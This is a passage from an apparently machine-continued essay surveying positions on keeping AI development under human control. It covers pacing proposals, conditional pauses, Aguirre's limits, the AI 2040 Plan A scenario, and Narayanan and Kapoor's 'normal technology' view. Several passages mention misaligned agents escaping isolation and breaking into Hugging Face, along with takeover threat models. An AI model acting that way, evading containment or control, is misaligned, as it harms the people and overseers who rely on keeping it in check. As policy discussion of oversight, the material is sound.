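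"Setting the direction" can mean predicting which experiment will work, a skill at which AI systems can overtake people. It can also mean deciding what AI development is for, how much risk is acceptable and who should benefit. These decisions are only partly a matter of skill, and more intelligence may not settle them, as in Kozlovski's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist. People can keep making these decisions however capable AI becomes, and Altman and Pachocki seem to have them in mind when they say that people should decide what is worth doing.

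But the two are connected, because a person who can't judge which research will succeed may not know which goals are realistic or what pursuing one will require. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role in a highly automated research programme to that of a funding body, which evaluates results and allocates resources without doing the research. Funding bodies have real influence over science, but they rely on expert reviewers, many of whom compete with the applicants and have reason to look for mistakes. If the reviewers are copies of the applicant, the funder still makes the formal decision but without much of the knowledge that used to inform it. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so people may need AI help with the steering they want to keep for themselves.

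Once people's judgement about research is no longer better than AI's, a company that chooses to keep research under human direction may have to accept slower progress while its rivals don't. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge that commercial and national competition is hard to escape, and want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary.

Steering from inside also leaves open who steers. Pachocki warned in March that a handful of people with a data centre might one day do the work of a corporation, which he said would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. Even if the stepwise plan succeeded completely, with every model corrigible and every safety estimate accurate, most people could still have no say over where AI development goes.

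## The view that development must be slowed or bounded

Supervising automated research from the inside gets harder as the research speeds up, so another group of proposals would limit the research itself, either to give people time to understand what it produces or to keep it from producing certain systems. Pacing limits how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work and public decisions can keep up. A conditional pause lets work continue until a stated warning sign appears, then stops it. A prohibition rules out certain kinds of system, no matter how carefully a developer builds them. Someone can consistently support one of these and reject another, as the chief executive of Anthropic does, even though people call all of them "slowing AI down".

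### The pacing letter and shared safety bars

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324. Signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which may be partly because it did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

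Pachocki went further in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Companies currently set their own conditions for continuing, in policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Pachocki wants these to grow into shared minimum safety standards that every developer must meet before scaling further. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. A developer that fell short would hold off further scaling and work on alignment and monitoring until it met the standards. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) adds that he wants regulators to make companies publish their progress towards recursive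 self-improvement.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, takes the same position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He writes that if developers can't meet the bars without slowing capability growth, they should put the bars first.

The effect of the bars depends on how high they are, which Pachocki does not specify. They would set the pace of the whole field if developers usually needed extra months to meet them, but would only flag occasional problems if developers usually passed without delay. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, leans towards the first reading. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she describes pacing as developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable standards, rather than as a delay of fixed length.

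### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published the same month. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident also persuaded him that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

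- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
- Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
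- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI soon did the same. Without evaluators, nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, though evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given its evaluators the full access it promised, because both want to protect their intellectual property.

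Amodei thinks the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

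This is a good argument about alignment research, but a more capable model will nearly always be more informative, so the same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely. The argument has to be combined with a judgement about how close models are to being dangerous. Amodei also says that society needs more time to deliberate about AI, and legislators could have used extra time for that in 2023 as well.

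### A speed limit between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei added principles for a law. One would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which people take no part. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one. People would use that time to study the new model. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

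In a hypothetical example of such a wait, a developer takes six months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the one after. The table gives the time it would take to build ten models.

| Wait before each new model can help | Time to build ten models | Time for the last five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 11 days |
| 14 days | 16 months | 81 days |
| 60 days | 30 months | 10 months |
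| 90 days | 39 months | 15 months |

The wait makes the most difference where acceleration would otherwise be fastest. Without it, the last five models arrive within 11 days of the fifth, far too quickly for anyone to examine each one. The real delay would be shorter than in the table, because the developer could keep working with older models during the wait. The rule limits how often a new model can join the research, but not how large an improvement each model makes.

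Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for its own models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. But postponing one training run does not necessarily slow a company's overall research, as OpenAI found when computing power moved from Astra to other models.

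Another of Amodei's principles would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He suggests no specific thresholds, which a qualified agency would choose. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. That would remove the concern about authoritarian states, so the case against pausing would rest on the benefits and on Amodei's confidence in safety, which Mowshowitz thinks he asserts without explaining.

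### Stopping at a trigger

A conditional pause does not interrupt development until something goes wrong. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes one based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops certain research and development activities. Other developers learn of the result and stop related work. The developers then analyse the capability, take precautions and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

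Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to decide who pauses. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together. They could also have one auditor test all their models, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. In each version, a dangerous discovery at one company would lead the others to pause too, which would address Anthropic's worry that a laboratory pausing alone mainly changes who leads.

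Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose instead to pause development when people no longer understand their own work. An independent auditor picks an important piece of research, such as a change to a training method. The staff responsible then explain its design, behaviour and findings without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they can't, they stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it until they can. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

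This trigger is close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control, since somebody has to understand the work well enough to answer for it. But auditors would not expect staff to explain a model's behaviour at the deepest level, because nobody in the industry can. A team could therefore pass while its model acquired aims that no one had noticed. Auditors who review one contribution at a time may also miss the combined effect of many sensible changes.

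### Closing the gates

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should prevent developers from building systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, breaks artificial general intelligence into these three properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth, and intelligence is competence at mental tasks. He considers each acceptable to a degree. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow and not very intelligent, and AlphaGo plays Go brilliantly but can do nothing else. He thinks a system with any two of the properties needs careful management.

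He proposes four measures. Developers would have to account for the computing power they use, and hard caps would limit how much they could use to train and run a model. Security features built into AI chips could help enforce the caps. Anyone who built a system high in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. More dangerous systems would face stricter regulation, and the most capable would need guarantees of safety and controllability before development.

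Aguirre's limits would still allow "Tool AI", which he thinks can provide nearly everything people want from the technology. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says that a tool is under meaningful human control if people make the important decisions and guarantees limit whatever it does alone. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure with a good reason to believe that figure. Engineers can already prove some properties of simple programs mathematically, such as that a person can switch the program off.

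Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building more independent systems once people have the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, but argues that humanity as a whole should make that decision. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute set similar conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence: broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

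The proposal has become more demanding since Aguirre published it in March 2025, when autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. Agents can now work for long periods on a wide range of expert tasks. A prohibition would originally have stopped developers from building something new, but it might now require them to restrict products people already use.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario in July 2026 that combines several kinds of limit. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

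In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the two governments declare their computing infrastructure and halt all new training runs worldwide. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", under which frontier companies publish their methods and give outsiders access to their models, but not to the parameters, which would let others run the models freely. If one country objects to something the other is doing, they discuss it and may agree to ban it.

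Progress must also be reversible. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States its own in Mongolia, so that each side's machines are within the other's reach. If the agreement collapsed, each government would be expected to destroy its own machines to keep the other from seizing them.

Plan A forbids a rapid intelligence explosion but lets capabilities keep growing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) lists spreading AI widely as another of Plan A's principles, so that several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.

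The AI Futures Project considered a longer and more complete halt, which it calls Plan S. It expects even a well-run version to collapse within a decade or so, perhaps into a more dangerous race. A long halt would also give secret projects time to catch up. The project would prefer Plan S if the agreement looked stable and more capable models would add little to safety research.

Plan A uses the time gained to solve alignment, a different purpose from Aguirre's. In a speculative epilogue, people hand control to AI systems once they are certain that those systems are aligned. Unlike the handoff that Pistillo and colleagues fear, this one would be deliberate and based on good evidence, but people would still give up control.

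### What a delay would cost

Supporters of slowing accept that it would delay benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Aguirre calls slower cures "a real cost". Suppose a year's delay leads to ten million deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would on average save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or one in 800. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may easily accept that a delay would do this, but someone who puts it at one in 10,000 can't, because no delay could reduce the risk by that much.

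Aguirre adds that people can wait for a safe version of advanced AI and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas a catastrophe would be irreversible. This is true of humanity as a whole, but less true of people who are seriously ill now. The harm from delay depends on the type of limit. Pacing the frontier leaves existing models available to doctors and scientists, and the economy in Plan A still grows very fast. Investors could still lose a great deal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market rests on expectations about AI.

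A delay could also make people less safe. Pachocki considers defence the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. But a faster defensive system is useful only if it is trustworthy, and he does not think the need for defence excuses recklessness. Exempting defensive work from a limit would help, but a model needs much the same skills to find and fix a security flaw as to exploit one.

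### Who would hold the brake

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could shut it down. A government with that power might use it against companies that displease it, or exempt its own military projects. Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam also suspects large companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

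The first complaint applies to any regulator, but it is more serious here because the power is so great. Without a regulator, that power stays with company executives, who already decide what to build and when to stop, and voters can't replace them. Lehane argues for public rules partly for this reason. The danger of favouritism also depends on how much discretion officials have. They have far less room to play favourites when enforcing a 60-day waiting period for everyone than when deciding which risks are "unacceptable" and should be blocked.

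Amodei and Lehane would apply the rules only to frontier developers, so small companies would be exempt until they became serious competitors. Whether incumbents gained would depend on what the rules limited. A single cap on capability would let other companies catch up while the leaders waited at the cap, whereas limiting every company to the same fixed rate of improvement from its current level would preserve the leaders' advantage. Expensive tests and audits would also favour companies with more money.

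Critics have some reason to suspect Amodei's motives, because one of his arguments for coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to give up commercial advantage or the American lead. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". The AI Futures Project answers this complaint better, since its Plan A deliberately lets companies elsewhere catch up.

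### Limits that miss the danger

A strict limit on AI development can still restrict the wrong thing. In a 2026 study, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Yet researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the intelligence explosion people worry about.

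A law might require a company to stop when agents do 90% of its research tasks. A company could reach that limit by automating routine work, with little effect on the speed or direction of its research. Letting agents choose what to investigate matters far more for human control, yet a company could do that while agents did only 60% of the tasks. A company near the limit could also invent small tasks for people to do. The measure would become less informative once developers had a reason to manipulate it, as happens with the scores that research agents learn to exploit.

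Caps on computing power are easier to define, but they weaken as methods improve. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap will allow abilities that once needed eight times as much. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader similarly objected that researchers might discover a method so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware, and that publishing research would spread it. Another participant replied that Plan A also tries to slow progress in methods. Kokotajlo was open to restricting what researchers may share if there were political support, but warned that this would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

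Interviews with 25 people can't establish how common these doubts are, and a flawed limit may still be better than none. But the doubts point to a conflict between catching the danger and preventing abuse. Precise rules restrain officials but are more likely to miss the danger, and officials can misuse the discretion they need to recognise an unexpected one.

### Building the option first

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, favour preparing to slow AI development but not slowing it yet. In an August 2026 essay, they identify three assumptions in the pacing letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They take all three seriously but think the evidence on how much automation will speed up progress is still unclear. Limited computing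 power or diminishing returns might keep capabilities growing at about their present rate. They therefore recommend measures that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated.

They even suggest that preparing the right safeguards might let people manage the risks of automated research while AI advances and spreads faster than it does today. This makes their proposal attractive to people who disagree about the danger, since someone who expects never to need a slowdown loses little by preparing for one. Pachocki and Amodei think some restraint is already needed.

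The option to slow development is useful only if somebody uses it in time. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed governments, and Fist and Khan can't rule out jumps in capability as large as that model's happening every week or even every day. An agency that began deliberating only after such a jump might be several models behind by the time it decided. Legislators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a short automatic halt after any unusually large jump. The halt would end unless officials extended it.

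## The view that existing institutions will keep control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI without drastic new policies or a technical breakthrough. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under the control of people and organisations. They doubt that rapid progress inside a few companies would soon transform the world outside them, an assumption behind most proposals to slow AI development.

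### Methods, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people often call "AI progress" into methods, products and adoption. Methods are the models and techniques that determine what AI can do. Products, such as coding agents, turn those methods into something useful. Adoption happens as people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of the products. It can't happen suddenly, even when methods improve suddenly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks arise from its use. On their account, even extremely fast research would not change society equally fast.

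Electricity is their main example. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took about 40 years.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on doctors having already made the diagnosis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers can't let a car learn from repeated crashes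 the way a chess program learns from lost games.

### Control with ordinary tools

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve everything an AI system does. They expect such a reviewer to become a rubber stamp, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival. They also doubt that alignment alone can prevent harm, since a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. They prefer a range of tools that engineers and regulators already use:

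- Audits check before and during use whether a system does what its developer intended.
- Monitoring alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- The principle of least privilege gives a system access only to what its task requires.
- Reversible actions let people undo mistakes.
- Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, though it can be hard to prove who caused it.

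The Hugging Face incident was a partial failure of this approach, because OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated. But the company responded much as an airline might after a serious accident.

The essay also answers the argument that competition will remove human control. Companies in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation commonly raced to cut safety costs, but these races subsided once regulators made companies bear the cost of their carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes.

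Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. A social harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than a crash is to a car, and regulators were slow to act. Gradual disempowerment looks more like social media in this respect, because there would be no single accident to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they say little about one of the main pressures on states.

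### What has held since 2025

The prediction of slow economic change has held up best. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite average growth in the American economy, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures support their account of adoption, but they don't measure whether people still control AI research.

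Unreliable agents may be part of the explanation. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about 24 months, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company could safely automate those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which would make it far less useful.

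Other expectations have proved less accurate. The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. By September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing more or less all the code at many companies, though he saw no clear improvement for users. In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues had accepted that agents could work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

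Their boldest prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025. A tie fits the claim that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but the prediction will fail if the bots keep improving.

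Narayanan and Kapoor have also become less confident about defence against hacking. In 2025 they expected AI tools to favour defenders, who can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. They now think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, governments could pay experts to find software flaws, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They consider this more robust than trying to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, since freely available models are only months behind the leading ones. But resilience requires many agencies and organisations to work together, and they concede that the American government is not good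 at that.

### Changing what is profitable to build

Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on how people use AI, but public policy can also influence what companies develop. Economists call this directed technical change. Inventors pursue what they expect to be profitable, so a government can influence what they invent by changing which inventions are profitable. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) applies the idea to technologies that affect workers.

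In their framework, an innovation's value to workers depends on three things: whether it complements or replaces their labour, how much of the income from producing the goods involved goes to labour, and how well paid the affected workers are. An earlier draft by Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) cites AI assistants that make people more productive as a labour-friendly innovation. A company deciding what to develop has little reason to consider the effect on wages across the economy.

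Suppose a developer can make one of two products for insurance companies. The table shows the gains and losses in millions of dollars.

| Product | Developer's profit | Insurers' gain | Claims handlers' wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that replaces claims handlers | 5 | 9 | −6 | 8 |
| Software that assists claims handlers | 4 | 1 | +2 | 7 |

Without intervention, the developer builds the replacement because it earns $1 million more. A subsidy of slightly over $1 million for the assistant would change the developer's decision, as would a tax of the same size on the replacement, such as a robot tax, or a public insurer's promise to buy enough copies of the assistant.

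The replacement still creates more total income, so the government could allow it and compensate the claims handlers. They would need $8 million to be as well off as they would be with the assistant. The developer and insurers gain $14 million from the replacement and $5 million from the assistant, so they could give up $9 million and still do as well as they would with the assistant. Compensation is therefore better for everyone if less than a ninth of the money is lost, for example to administration. If more is lost, the assistant is the better choice. This illustrates Korinek and Stiglitz's finding that steering technology is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient.

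They also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first but decline beyond a critical point, after which redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering then focuses more on human well-being than on making workers productive. In the extreme case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, where almost nobody's work is needed, subsidies for worker-friendly AI would do little to preserve people's bargaining power.

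A subsidy can work even if AI agents do the research, as long as the company directs them towards profit. But officials have to know which technology to favour, and the payment has to outweigh what the company would give up. A loss of $1 million is easy to offset, but it may be impossible to pay a company enough if it believes that automating its research will decide who leads the industry. In slides from 2022, Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that human decisions drive technological progress "for now, at least".

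### The Collingridge dilemma

Steering also has to happen at the right time. The British scholar David Collingridge described why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it has become expensive. *Radical Optionality* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI, where governments are tempted to wait because they are uncertain, but waiting carries its own risks.

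The best time to act is after a technology's effects become clear but before it becomes too hard to change. Suppose a technology becomes hard to change after ten years. Its effects take four years of use to appear, and researchers and legislators need another two years to respond. That leaves four years to act. If the technology spreads faster, its effects appear sooner, but researchers and legislators still need two years.

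| Speed of spread | Response ready after | Change becomes costly after | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| Twice as fast | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Three times as fast | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months | None |
| Four times as fast | 3 years | 2 years 6 months | 6 months too late |

Doubling the speed cuts the time left by three quarters, and tripling the speed leaves none. Governments can regain some of that time by preparing a response in advance or by requiring developers to keep their systems easy to change.

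If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations limit how fast AI spreads, faster research may not shorten this interval much. Their argument is weakest for AI developers that adopt their own systems.

### Research inside a developer

A hospital that wants to use an AI system has to buy it, train its staff, satisfy regulators and answer to patients. An AI developer can give a new model to its own engineers the same day. The engineers already understand the technology, their work is mostly on computers, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time without hurting anyone. This helps explain why Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code so quickly. Shortages of computing power or data may still slow research, but they don't give people control over it.

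Internal use also weakens the essay's claim that the speed of research matters less because risks come mainly from deployment. When a developer uses a model to build its successor, deployment and research are the same activity.

The public may not see this happening. In a 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper examine how American and European rules treat AI systems that companies use internally, and find three gaps. It is often unclear whether the rules cover these systems. Assessments made at one moment can miss later changes to a system. Regulators also depend on companies for information about what happens inside them. Requiring approval before public release would not close these gaps, and could lengthen the time during which only the developer has access to its best model.

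After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, concluded that voluntary reports from companies were insufficient. According to the institute, he called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally.

### The defenders' answer

Narayanan replied to this kind of worry in September, after Anthropic published its estimates of how much research AI leads. He argues that delegating tasks to AI is far from automating the whole process. AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people will still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to define. He considers this human bottleneck "a good thing", because people can stay in control without checking every task if the process has enough points where they can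 intervene.

Experiments suggest that the bottleneck still existed in mid-2026. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use to answer them. The original researchers reviewed the results and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments but abandoned promising ideas on weak evidence, stuck with poor ones, and left more than half of the budget unspent.

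Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar weakness with a different test. They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gains. Neither result shows that the weakness will last. The calculation with Amdahl's law also showed that developers gain most from removing a human bottleneck when little else is slowing them down.

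Narayanan also replies that even recursive self-improvement would not quickly transform the world, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. An AI system might design a cancer drug in a day, but the clinical trials could still take 10 to 15 years. This is a good reason to doubt sudden benefits, but it is less reassuring about harm, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned agent would not have to wait either; the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone there adopting them.

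Narayanan accepts that people could lose control if full recursive self-improvement took them out of the loop. He would therefore regulate that closed loop, which he considers a more important and practical target than the amount of computing power a developer uses. This adds to the 2025 essay, which approved of regulators focusing more on how AI is used than on how it is developed.

The policy writer Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was expressing his own views, makes a similar distinction between weak and strong recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Weak recursion means using a technology to make more and better versions of it, as metalworkers used iron tools to make iron. Strong recursion means that a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026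 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Ball regards this as weak recursion, because he suspects that people still specify most of the tasks. He supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI companies, as well as embedded evaluators and audits, but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

It is hard to decide when the loop has closed. A director who signs off on a weekly summary would satisfy a rule that only required human involvement. A useful rule would have to depend on whether people understand the research well enough to change its direction, and whether they ever do. Auditors could check this only with access to the company's internal work.

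In this hardest case, the defenders rely on rules that mostly don't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support, and legislation on frontier AI is still pending. Collingridge's dilemma gives legislators a reason not to wait. In August, Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous, so a rule against fully autonomous research would currently require little change. Complying would be far more expensive for a company whose latest models already depended on a process that no one there could run without AI.

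## The view that human control is the wrong goal or never existed

The five positions above assume that people have some control over AI development and should keep it. Several writers on technology think people never had it. Others ask which people would hold it, since a handful of executives or officials could keep AI under "human control" while everyone else had no say. A few philosophers and AI researchers doubt that humans should stay in control.

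### Technology without a designer

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the classic case against human control in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964). He wrote about "technique", meaning any standardised, rational method of reaching a goal, including bureaucracy and propaganda as well as machines. According to *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology, technique grows partly because people use more of it to repair the damage it does. Environmental movements, for example, respond to pollution by calling for regulation, planning and new technology. On this account, AI systems that monitor other AI systems and audits of AI companies would be more technique, even if they were useful.

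Many readers took Ellul for a fatalist, which he denied. He was describing where society would probably go if people kept adapting to technique without thinking, and he believed that individuals could resist. But he didn't propose a political solution because he didn't see a way to one.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) asked why so many serious people had come to believe that technology follows its own course. He called the idea bizarre on its surface but thought it raised real puzzles, such as why large technical systems seem to grow by themselves. He also saw that it could be a convenient excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for Nazi crimes, and Winner rejected that defence. He quoted a similar objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy: "Men may be captives, but only of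 other men." People who believe that weapons control them may stop looking for the officials who order the weapons.

In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the computer scientist Edward Lee attacks "digital creationism", the belief that every feature of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate decision. After 40 years in engineering, he concluded that existing tools, libraries and programming languages shape software more than its engineers' decisions do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copied the boats that came home, so in a sense the sea selected the designs. He argues that software engineers likewise introduce mutations, and that users and the surrounding culture determine which survive. Software also changes the users who shape it, as Facebook does.

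Lee's answer to the question in his title is therefore no: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have."

### What people could still lose

Lee argues persuasively that nobody designs the course of technology from above. But people can have some control without having complete control, and they can lose what they have. Lee himself says that gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker, and if people can reliably redirect technology in this way, they have control as Chin and colleagues define it.

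In Lee's account, people produce the variants and choose among them, even if nobody plans the result. When AI agents write the variants and automatic tests pick the winners, people lose both roles. One can therefore accept Lee's argument and still worry about what people lose through automation.

The tracking condition for meaningful human control is harder to apply when a system can influence its users' reasons. A system might respond perfectly to those reasons because it has spent months shaping them. To find out whether people control such a system, an auditor would also have to ask how they came to have those reasons.

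Even if Lee is right about the facts, it doesn't follow that people should stop trying to direct technology. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, the view that technology largely sets its own course and shapes society. If voters believe a technology is unavoidable, they have nothing to decide. Lee doesn't conclude that people should give up on directing technology. He recommends incentives, penalties, public education and rules about how people use it. Lee (2024) argues in *Are We In Control?* that even a series of entirely ethical design decisions gives little assurance against bad outcomes, so ethical engineers would not be enough.

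He is too pessimistic about bans, however. He says that outlawing specific technologies won't work, and that breaking up monopolies could make matters worse by speeding up mutation. Yet he also says that intervening at any point in the loop between technology and culture can change the result, and a ban is one such intervention, because it changes which products can make money. His main evidence is the failure of privacy laws, but these mostly left people to click through terms they hadn't read, and so did little to change what was profitable. The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks Darwinian principles quite likely do apply to society, but denies that social scientists would have to change their practices substantially as a result. The same may be true of legislators.

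### Why some choices last and others don't

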